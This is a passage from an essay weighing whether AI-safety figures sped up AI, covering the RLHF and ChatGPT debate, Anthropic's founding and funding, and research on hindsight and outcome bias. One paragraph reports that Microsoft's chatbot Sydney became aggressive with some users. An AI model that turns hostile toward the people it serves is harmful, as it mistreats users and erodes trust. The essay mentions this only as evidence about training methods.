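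Christiano replied that OpenAI had tuned one GPT-3.5 model by imitation and a later one with RLHF, and that comparisons he had seen found real but modest differences. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its chat format, its ease of use and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. He thought public perception had fallen well behind what the models could do and would have caught up soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so on this view releasing ChatGPT brought public attention forward by a few months. He granted that the release might still have been a very destructive decision.

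He also objected that if every event as important as ChatGPT counted for $10 billion, the effects would add up to far more than AI investment could plausibly have varied. He later corrected this, because independent influences partly cancel, so their variances add up rather than their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

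Part of the disagreement was about what counted as AI investment. Habryka meant a total of $200–500 billion for 2023, including money that companies such as Google spent internally. Once Christiano understood this, he said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised the total by $10 billion, or 2–5%. A third commenter thought the total was much too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, which is much harder to attribute to one product.

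| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Part of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small, since imitation would have had a similar effect | At least half |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Certain sooner or later | Doubtful in the period that mattered |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building very powerful systems, and so each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. He was also more worried about a race that drew in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories. The two men's estimates differ by about a factor of five in the middle of their ranges, which is a much smaller disagreement than there seemed to be in their first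 exchange.

Neither range estimates the effect of RLHF research. If at least half of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, Habryka's 8–16 weeks become at least 4–8, provided nobody else would have developed the method in time. He and Christiano disagreed about whose choices to count as part of the decision. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good regardless. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if colleagues had argued that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. If Schulman would have gone ahead whatever his colleagues said, RLHF would have been developed anyway. If they could have dissuaded him, he could still have replaced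 Christiano, but that doesn't show that anybody would have replaced the whole group of safety-minded researchers.

Replaceability also limits the benefits that Christiano claims. He accepted that others would eventually have developed RLHF, but argued that developing it early let researchers start sooner on the next problems. He also raised a strong objection to this argument, that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, because most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If the head start was little use, even a small speed-up might outweigh it.

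A chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, nicknamed Sydney, provided some evidence about how much RLHF mattered. Sydney became aggressive with some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next best alternative to RLHF did not give a viable product. Another commenter blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney by imitation alone, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. The evidence is weak because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model and because Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its ability to search the web.

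Both men could be right about the quality of the models. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot based largely on how rarely it will embarrass them. Researchers could test this by training the same model once on good example dialogues and once with RLHF, then counting the bad answers each version gives to people who try to provoke it. To learn whether somebody else would have developed the method, they would need records of what laboratories with no ties to Christiano's colleagues were planning in 2021 and 2022.

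A change of view about alignment affects only part of this dispute. Christiano granted that if training on human judgements cannot work as an approach to alignment, most of the benefits he claimed are not real. Someone who comes to believe it cannot work should think worse of his research. But that belief gives them no reason to revise their estimate of how many weeks sooner advanced AI will arrive because of ChatGPT, or of how likely Schulman was to build it anyway.

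### Founding and funding AI companies

Christiano thought there was a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models at all. Habryka charged more broadly that the AI risk movement had shortened timelines by helping to found the leading companies (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic).

Anthropic's founders came out of the movement or were close to it, and its first large investors were people worried about AI risk. For OpenAI and DeepMind, by contrast, a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* knew only of conferences where some of OpenAI's future founders had talked, and of a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had accidentally persuaded one of DeepMind's founders to work on general AI. The commenter pointed out that meeting at such an event is very different from owing a company's existence to it. Another reader listed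 researchers who would have worked on AI anyway, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Even if the movement was essential to all three companies, other people might have founded similar companies later. The reader who put the speed-up at less than four years supposed that the movement had given research on general AI a ten-year head start. Without it, demand from video games and other industries would still have made computer chips cheaper, and eventually somebody would have persuaded investors to pay for a large model. Research would have begun later but moved faster, because powerful hardware would already have existed. The reader conceded that this argument fails if progress depended mainly on a long series of insights, each building on the last, but thought that experimenting on better hardware had mattered more.

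Another participant in the Lightcone thread described an expected speed-up of a decade as extreme and gave about a 3% chance that the actual speed-up had exceeded ten years. That chance alone adds at least 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 years, or almost four months, to the expected speed-up. This is about the same as Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT, although the two figures are for very different decisions.

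The participants also disagreed about how much harm a speed-up does. One reader thought the movement had sped up AI by five years. Someone who had helped to revive LessWrong after its decline in 2016 would not give up the site's whole history to get those years back, because without it people would have put perhaps a hundredth as much direct effort into the alignment problem. At that rate, five extra years would add very little. But this comparison assumes the rate would have stayed that low, and more researchers would surely have taken up the problem as AI improved, even without LessWrong. So part of the benefit of the movement's early start was also a speed-up, in this case of alignment work that would have happened later anyway.

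A similar exchange in 2026 concerned "capacity-building", which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on catastrophic risks. One side suggested that if the three companies count as its results, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a public record of having worried about AI early and for altruistic reasons. He found it plausible, but not obvious, that the harm was greater overall. Another participant, who agreed with much of this, thought that a world without the movement would have faced the dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully.

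Habryka is right that harms and benefits need the same boundary, but that rule leaves open where to draw it. If there had been no movement, there would have been neither its warnings nor its help to AI companies. If the movement had issued the same warnings but refused to help found such companies, most of the benefits might have remained and many of the harms would have been avoided. The critics mostly have this second alternative in mind, and it is closer to a choice that people faced. In the same exchange, Habryka said he thought some capacity-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending largely on whether it led people into jobs that rewarded them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what was happening.

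#### Investing in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, was one of Anthropic's first large investors. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that critics wrongly assume AI would have progressed much more slowly without his investment. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he believed that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. The investments do best when AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks his donations are most needed.

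If Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, his investment had little effect on whether Anthropic existed, but it could still have affected what kind of company Anthropic became. Tallinn understood that the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, and he thought it plausible, though unclear, that having safety-minded backers helped them to recruit. Other investors could have replaced his money more easily than his reputation. The computer engineer Wei Dai declined a chance to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or acquire a financial reason to think well of the company, and both reasons apply whether or not Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere.

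Tallinn accepted one version of the criticism. Under some decision theories, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. If all safety-minded investors justify investing on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise provide the money, together they may provide a great deal that nobody else would have. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the concession, doubted that these theories apply here. He thought people's decisions depend on so many personal differences that one investor's reasoning is probably almost unrelated to another's.

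#### The case against the company

Anthropic's critics begin with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei led much of the effort to scale up the GPT models, and by the critics' count, the data used to train them grew about 100-fold in three years and the computation 10,000-fold. The critics argue that no other company was ready to train on text at that scale. They say that Google's head of AI research could not persuade its executives to invest much more in language models even after GPT-3, and that Google made them an emergency priority only after ChatGPT. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. In their view, Amodei's group then made the race worse by founding a competitor.

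The critics also think much of the safety work was replaceable. They argue that customers and regulators would have forced any company to make its chatbot reasonably polite, so Anthropic's founders deserve little credit for that. The company's defenders tend to say that rivals would have scaled up language models anyway but would have done less safety research. Both positions could be partly right, but each side has to show why one kind of work was so much more replaceable than the other.

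Google's slowness is evidence that the technology was not about to arrive from elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence of a delay of several years, because Google had trained a very large language model, PaLM, before ChatGPT appeared. The critics' account of events inside OpenAI also relies heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. Another commenter objected that if everyone worried about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main result is that people who aren't worried do the work, and that a small delay would not be worth this.

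#### Carlsmith's comparison

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to leave Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judged the company to be good for the world in expectation. He thought a leading AI company could do valuable things that few others could, such as studying the alignment of the most advanced models, publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour and supporting good regulation. He estimated that this outweighed what Anthropic added to the AI race. He also felt worse about the AI landscape of the time when he imagined it without Anthropic.

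Carlsmith gave reasons to distrust this thought experiment. Someone imagining a world without Anthropic can easily forget that its staff would all be doing something else. Some might be doing better safety work in governments or non-profits, and one argument against Anthropic is that it concentrates so many safety-minded people in one company. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on its doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

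Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He could still consider the company good on balance because he thought the danger would be greater without it. In his view, the only respectable argument for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was that somebody else would otherwise do it. He supported efforts to restrain every developer at once, so that this argument would no longer apply. But he did not think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors seemed determined to continue regardless.

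Carlsmith also separated the company's effect from his own. An employee usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. Pace made the same point by comparing the Berkeley office to a branch of a large company. But a particular job can be an exception, and Carlsmith believed some people were doing good safety work inside organisations he thought more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He therefore did not treat his verdict on the company as decisive.

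Someone who asks whether "Anthropic" was a good idea may mean any of several decisions, and judging each one requires a separate account of what would have happened without it.

| Decision | What to imagine instead | What is most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's early investment | Venture capitalists provide the money | How much the first investors influenced strategy and recruitment |
| Founding Anthropic in 2021 | The founders stay at OpenAI or go elsewhere | Whether OpenAI would have faced less competition or been less careful |
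| Carlsmith's move in 2025 | He works elsewhere and Anthropic hires somebody else | How much better he is at the job than the next candidate |
| The movement's help to AI companies | The movement gives warnings but no help | How long others would have taken to build similar companies |

To judge the decision to found Anthropic, an evaluator has to start in 2021 and ask how OpenAI and Google would have behaved over the next four years without it. Imagining the AI landscape of 2025 without Anthropic is a poor way to do this, because the race was well under way by then and Anthropic may have contributed to it. That comparison is better suited to someone deciding whether to join the company in 2025.

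Some of the evidence must be private. Researchers could test Tallinn's claim against the venture capital offers that Anthropic turned down in 2021. Google's and Microsoft's plans from before ChatGPT would show how close they were to building something similar, and records of why competitors moved their release dates would show whether Anthropic had hurried them. Researchers could also ask the company's early employees what other jobs they had considered. None of this would show what the world would look like today without the company, but it could rule out some of the more extreme claims on both sides.

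### Being right about AI

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists and was dismayed that most people there wanted to talk about AI. He published an article warning that a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals was being distracted by speculation about a technology that did not exist. Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had plainly been wrong. He now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk.

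Matthews thought his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society, not failing to share the exact views of the people he met, who disagreed among themselves and still do. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it, and he had distrusted any argument that required much imagination. He now has much more trust in the people who predicted such change. He cites forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, which were very accurate about AI in 2025 but badly underestimated companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews was writing, it was on course for $650–700 billion.

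These are good reasons to take the forecasters seriously. Matthews also wrote that people who took AI seriously in 2015 had been able to do "incredibly impactful work". He named Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of the internal workings of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. But a large impact can be good or bad. If AI had stalled in 2016, neither safety research nor help in founding AI companies would have changed the risk of catastrophe much. Because it did not stall, both could have large effects. The forecasters' success is therefore a reason to think that the possible good and the possible harm are both larger than they seemed, but it does not show which is greater.

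In a reply about the possible harm, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argued that people who saw early how powerful AI could become went on to build it. Christiano and Amodei helped to invent RLHF. A small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more data and computation. This made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. henryaj quotes Hao's account that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single model, while many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that this would work.

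henryaj compared these people unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible. Szilard first urged his colleagues to keep such ideas secret and pressed for an American bomb only when he thought the Germans were building one. In the case of AI, henryaj saw no sign that anybody else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models, so secrecy might have worked. The comparison makes the essay's argument depend on how close the rivals were, and henryaj admitted that what would have happened otherwise is unknown. The colleagues' doubts suggest that Amodei was hard to replace within OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. They say less about how long the rest of the world would have taken.

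A sceptic who commented on Matthews's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued instead that the movement had made very little difference. Films had familiarised people with the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier, and governments and religious leaders might have spoken up anyway once chatbots improved. In the sceptic's view, companies would have studied their models' inner workings and tried to make them reliable because customers want that. The sceptic, who admitted to knowing little about the field, concluded that the movement might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and the welfare of farmed chickens.

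This objection is hard to reconcile with henryaj's. The movement did little harm if AI would have developed in much the same way without it, but it changed a great deal if it was essential to scaling up language models. Someone could accept both objections by arguing that the movement was hard to replace in building AI but easy to replace in making it safe. Anthropic's critics believe roughly this, but each claim needs its own evidence.

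Defenders replied that the movement had helped create better-staffed government AI safety institutes, independent organisations that test models, and programmes that train new researchers. They added that even work which would have happened eventually is worth more when it happens sooner. Another commenter objected that listing more such things did not answer the sceptic, who had questioned whether they reduce the risk at all. A defender granted this but pointed out that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so nobody could have prevented one. Until that changes, evidence about the movement's benefits will mostly concern intermediate results.

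One participant cited a quick search for recent papers as evidence on whether customer demand alone would have produced research into models' inner workings. The search suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind led the field, with OpenAI well behind and other companies much further back. Customer demand should affect all of these companies, so it can't easily explain such a large difference. But the leading companies also differ from the rest in size and in how much they publish, and the participant expected disagreement about which papers to count. A better test would compare companies of similar size and follow how their safety research changed when people from the movement joined or left.

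Another commenter counted the founders' planned donations as a benefit. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the commenter put at about $37.8 billion at current valuations, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever paid out. Much of it might go to global health and animal welfare, the causes that Matthews feared AI would displace. If so, his worry about the movement's priorities could prove mistaken even if its work on AI did no good. But the donations can be credited to Anthropic's founding only to the extent that the founders would otherwise have had less to give, and several had already held senior jobs at OpenAI. Anyone who counts this money in the movement's favour must also count whatever the company has added to the risk of catastrophe.

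## What an outcome reveals about the quality of a decision

When people conclude that a past choice did harm, they often infer that whoever made it had poor judgement. This inference can be fair, since careless people presumably cause more accidents than careful ones. But psychologists have found that people make it too readily, for two reasons. Once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). They also rate a decision by its result even when they learn nothing new from it about the thinking behind the decision (outcome bias).

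### Hindsight bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that started research on hindsight bias (reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*; Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, about 370 students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff gave some students no result and told the rest that one of four possible outcomes had happened, which was false in three cases out of four. The students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. The average estimate for a British victory was 34% among 20 students who had heard no result and 57% among 20 who had been told that the British won. Hearing of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

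Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Those who believed the British had won thought it very relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkas had won thought it much less relevant. Similarly, the old warning signs about FTX probably stand out more to anyone looking back now than they did before the collapse.

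Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had heard an outcome to answer as they would have without it. The bias hardly shrank, from 10.8 points to 9.2. When he asked another 94 students to guess the estimates of people who didn't know the outcome, those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. He also describes a study in which participants estimated the likelihood of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened.

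Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers by 2012, according to a review by Roese and Vohs (2012). *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), the largest recent replication of Fischhoff's second experiment, had 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60. This means the average estimates of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by 0.60 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of those who don't.

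FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications alongside this successful one. Both failures also examined symptoms of depression, so they may be two reports of one study. A replication with 431 people in Brazil found no difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. The effect is probably real, because much other research supports it, but its size may depend a good deal on the participants and the stories used.

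### Outcome bias

A reviewer with hindsight bias may condemn a decision because the bad result now seems to have been likely. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether results also affect ratings of a decision when everybody knows the true odds. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about medical decisions. In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate.

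Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a physician's decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the average gap was 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured decisions that turned out well.

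A reader might suspect that the physician knew something the story left out, so Baron and Hershey had 40 people rate choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, his choice scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so what he had missed also swayed participants. Similarly, a funder that turned down a risky project may look foolish if the project later thrives, even if the refusal was sensible.

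In the last of the five experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck contains few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet students tended to trust the classmate more after two wins than after two losses, even though the winning classmate had reasoned worse. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

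Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the effect was d = 0.77. Both effects were much larger than in the original experiment, where participants rated every version and many remembered their earlier answers.

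The replication also makes it less clear that the original finding shows a mistake, because the average participant thought that outcomes should count and was therefore following a rule they accepted. Only 44 participants thought that outcomes should not count, though they showed the bias too (d = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Some participants may, reasonably, have understood "evaluate the decision" to include how well it worked. The experiment with the decks is better evidence of a mistake, because participants had to say whom they would trust with the next choice.

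Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so their experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance results affect people's judgements of how ethical a decision was.

### Coaches, football clubs and company boards

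Basketball coaches make similar mistakes when they judge their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey had not tested. Coaches also have something at stake, unlike students who rate an imaginary physician. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined how coaches in the NBA, the American professional league, change their strategy. The margin in a close game is mostly luck, so a one-point loss shows little more about a line-up than a one-point win. Using data from more than 20,000 games, they found that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, an account by one of the three. The pattern held even when everyone had expected the team to lose. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, these hasty changes lead to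 about one extra loss per team each season.

European football clubs seem to judge their managers in the same way. *For What It's Worth* (Van Ours, 2025) studied the top divisions of five countries from 2017 to 2025, in which clubs replaced a manager mid-season 264 times. To separate luck from quality, it used "expected goals", an estimate of how many goals an average team would have scored from the same shots. In all five leagues, a club was more likely to replace its manager if it had won few points in its last three matches. The quality of its play in those matches had a clear effect only in Germany. The model also included the club's results over the whole season compared with bookmakers' odds, which may already reflect some of the quality of play, so the study may understate how much attention clubs pay to it.

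Football clubs that had been getting worse results than they deserved usually improved after changing manager, by 0.24 to 0.42 points a match. Van Ours thinks they would have improved anyway, as their luck returned to normal. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, compared clubs that dismissed a manager with similar clubs that did not. Dismissals after poor play improved results, but after bad luck, results recovered whether or not the manager stayed. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias under Pressure*, found that clubs under pressure to perform show more outcome bias, mainly after bad luck.

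Researchers disagree about whether company boards blame chief executives for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a board would dismiss its chief executive, although no single executive controls an industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* rejects the conclusion that boards widely blame executives for bad luck. It argues that the data fit boards that compare each company with its industry and learn efficiently from the result. The football studies are more convincing because expected goals let researchers measure luck directly.

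### Whether people can avoid these biases

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to be enough to correct it. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, part of the CIA, describes experiments in which psychologists told people about hindsight biases and encouraged them to compensate, without success. It compares these biases to optical illusions, which persist even after people know about them.

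*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a better result. Participants who knew an outcome initially gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to estimate as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students had answered only one version of the question. Making both estimates may help people notice the difference between them, though participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted a lower number.

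Outcome bias may be easier to reduce. Aiyer and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which people relied less on the outcome when researchers first drew their attention to the decision-makers' intentions. A reviewer of an old grant could therefore write down and rate the funder's reasons before looking at the results. The reasons should come from documents written at the time, because later accounts can be biased too. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles.

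### When an outcome is good evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) discusses when judging by them is justified, but Baron and Hershey's earlier paper already contains much of the answer. Participants in its experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but real reviewers seldom do. They may not know what warnings a manager received or how carefully anyone read them. A bad outcome is then evidence about what they cannot see, and Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to suspect bad decisions when a space shuttle is lost. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their reviewers.

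Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, shows how strong the clue is:

Credence in good judgement after a failure = P(good) × P(failure if good) / [P(good) × P(failure if good) + P(poor) × P(failure if poor)]

Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a funder has good judgement. If funders with good judgement fail 40% of the time and those with poor judgement fail 60% of the time, one failure lowers the reviewer's confidence to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%. If the funder instead makes long-shot grants, which fail 90% of the time for funders with good judgement and 95% of the time for those with poor judgement, one failure lowers the reviewer's confidence only to about 49%.

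| | Failure rate, good deciders | Failure rate, poor deciders | Credence after one failure | After five failures in a row | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 40% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 60% |
| Long-shot grants | 90% | 95% | 49% | 43% | 67% |
| Heart operation, all facts known | 8% | 8% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Seven or eight failures in a row by a long-shot funder should lower our confidence in its judgement as much as one failure by an ordinary decision-maker. A single success is much more informative than a single failure, because good long-shot funders succeed twice as often as poor ones (10% against 5%). It is therefore fairer to judge such a funder by how often its grants succeed than by one failure.

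The last row shows why Baron and Hershey's students should have ignored the outcome. Once the physician has chosen the operation, the patient has an 8% chance of dying whether the choice was careful or careless. Most reviewers know only part of how a decision was made, and the more they know, the less the outcome can add. If a reviewer can already see most of the reasoning in the original memos, the relevant failure rates might be 48% and 52%, and a failure would lower the credence only to 48%.

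Hindsight bias can make a failure look easier to foresee than it was. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a decider is good, and that good deciders fail 40% of the time and bad ones 60%. Learning of a failure should lower the reviewer's confidence to 40%. But if hindsight makes the reviewer think that only 20% of good deciders would have missed the danger, their confidence falls to 25%.

People can also learn from an outcome how likely similar decisions are to succeed in future. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four wars like the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkas, and then hears of another Gurka victory. The judge can reasonably raise the estimated chance of such a victory, say from two in four to three in five. This is not hindsight bias, so long as the judge doesn't also claim to have known it all along. A funder may likewise learn from a failed grant that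 a kind of research is harder than anyone thought, without thinking worse of the staff who approved the grant.

The points above concern how well people decided. Whether a bad result should also increase their blame is a separate question, known as the problem of moral luck.

### Many decisions with one final outcome

Coaches and surgeons produce many separate results, so their luck tends to even out over a career. Thousands of people have made decisions meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, but those decisions all share one final outcome, which is whether the catastrophe happens.

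Suppose that a funder made 20 grants to prevent such a catastrophe and it happened anyway. A reviewer starts with a 50% credence that the funder has good judgement, and uses the ordinary failure rates of 40% for grants made with good judgement and 60% for those made with poor judgement. Counting 20 separate failures would lower that credence to 0.03%. But the grants all failed in a single event, and counting it as one failure lowers the credence only to 40%.

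Even 40% is too severe, because it assumes that the funder's judgement greatly affects the chance of a catastrophe. The imaginary research centre changed the risk by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Suppose the risk is 20% if the funder chose its grants well and 20.4% if it chose them badly. A catastrophe would then lower a 50% credence that the funder chose well to 49.5%, and the absence of one would raise it to 50.1%. A reviewer would learn little from either outcome, and nobody would be alive to review the decision if the catastrophe were human extinction.

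A catastrophe that people survived would be better evidence about the decisions of a company whose system caused it than about a single grant, because the company's choices could change the risk far more and investigators might be able to trace what went wrong. Most of the decisions that people in the field argue about, such as opening an office or making a small grant, have less effect on the risk and are harder to link to an outcome.

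### Using a revised belief instead of a result

The final outcome is not yet known, so people who judge past decisions about AI often treat their own latest estimate of the risk as if it were a result. The same old strategy may seem a failure to someone who has come to think catastrophe is likely and a success to someone who has become optimistic.

Such an estimate is weaker evidence than a result because it leaves both outcomes possible. In the earlier example of an ordinary decision, a reviewer's credence in good judgement would fall from 50% to 40% after a failure and rise to 60% after a success. If the reviewer now thinks that failure is 80% likely, the credence should be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. That is a drop of six points, compared with ten after an actual failure. This assumes that whatever changed the reviewer's mind gave no other evidence about the decision-maker.

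A larger problem is that the reviewer's new view may be wrong. Everybody can agree on the score of a basketball game, but informed people have moved in opposite directions on AI risk. Noosphere89 became far less worried, while Matthews became much more worried. If each of them judged old decisions by their new view, one could think better of a funder and the other worse of the same funder, even though neither had learned anything about how it made its choices.

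A reviewer who judges past decisions by their own current beliefs is partly measuring how much the decision-makers agreed with them. For example, a funder may have acted on the belief that alignment is hard, while the reviewer now believes it is easy. If the reviewer is right, the funder's mistake is some evidence of poor judgement. But if the reviewer has no better record than the funder, and no evidence that the funder lacked, the disagreement counts equally against the reviewer. Using one belief to judge a hundred decisions also doesn't produce a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because a mistake in that belief would distort all hundred verdicts.

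Hindsight bias may make matters worse. The experiments gave people a definite result, so they do not show how much a change of opinion alone affects memory. Such a change probably has some effect, because someone who has slowly become convinced of something can easily forget having been unsure. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who underestimate how much they had to learn may remember few surprises in the past and then meet many in the future. Reviewers can at least check their own writing about AI from the time of the decision.

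A new belief is better evidence that a past decision was poor when the reasons for the belief include a flaw in that decision. If a funder's staff overestimated a project's benefits because of an arithmetic error that any careful reader could have caught, the error shows poor work regardless of how the project turns out. Because the evidence is the error itself, a reviewer with the opposite view of AI risk should give it the same weight.

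### Forecasts that have already resolved

Football analysts faced a milder version of this problem, because matches have so few goals that luck can decide the result. Expected goals helped because, as van Ours notes, earlier research had found that they predict a team's future performance better than recent goals do. A reviewer of decisions about AI risk could look for a similar substitute for outcomes. The best available is often a set of forecasts that the decision-makers wrote down at the time and that have since proved right or wrong.

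Suppose that good judges answer 70% of yes-or-no questions about the next year of AI correctly and poor judges 55%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a person is a good judge should become about 83% confident after seeing that person answer 15 out of 20 correctly. Anyone could learn far less about one funder's judgement from whether a catastrophe happened.

The calculation assumes the 20 answers are independent, but forecasts about AI often aren't. If most of the questions depend on whether companies will keep building larger models, a person who is right about that will get nearly all of them right. The questions must also be hard enough to separate good judges from poor ones. If almost anyone would have scored 15 out of 20, that score should leave the credence at 50%.

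The reviewer needs the whole record too. People publicise their successes, and the study of Nixon's trips suggests that they misremember the rest, so forecasts count most when the forecaster published them with a probability and a clear test. A single event can't prove such a forecast wrong. If one person gave an event an 80% chance and another gave it 40%, and the event happens, the result favours the first by two to one. That is modest evidence, so the reviewer has to accumulate it over many questions. Events that the forecaster controlled should carry little weight, because a company that correctly predicts its own release date has shown that it can keep to a schedule, not that it forecasts well.

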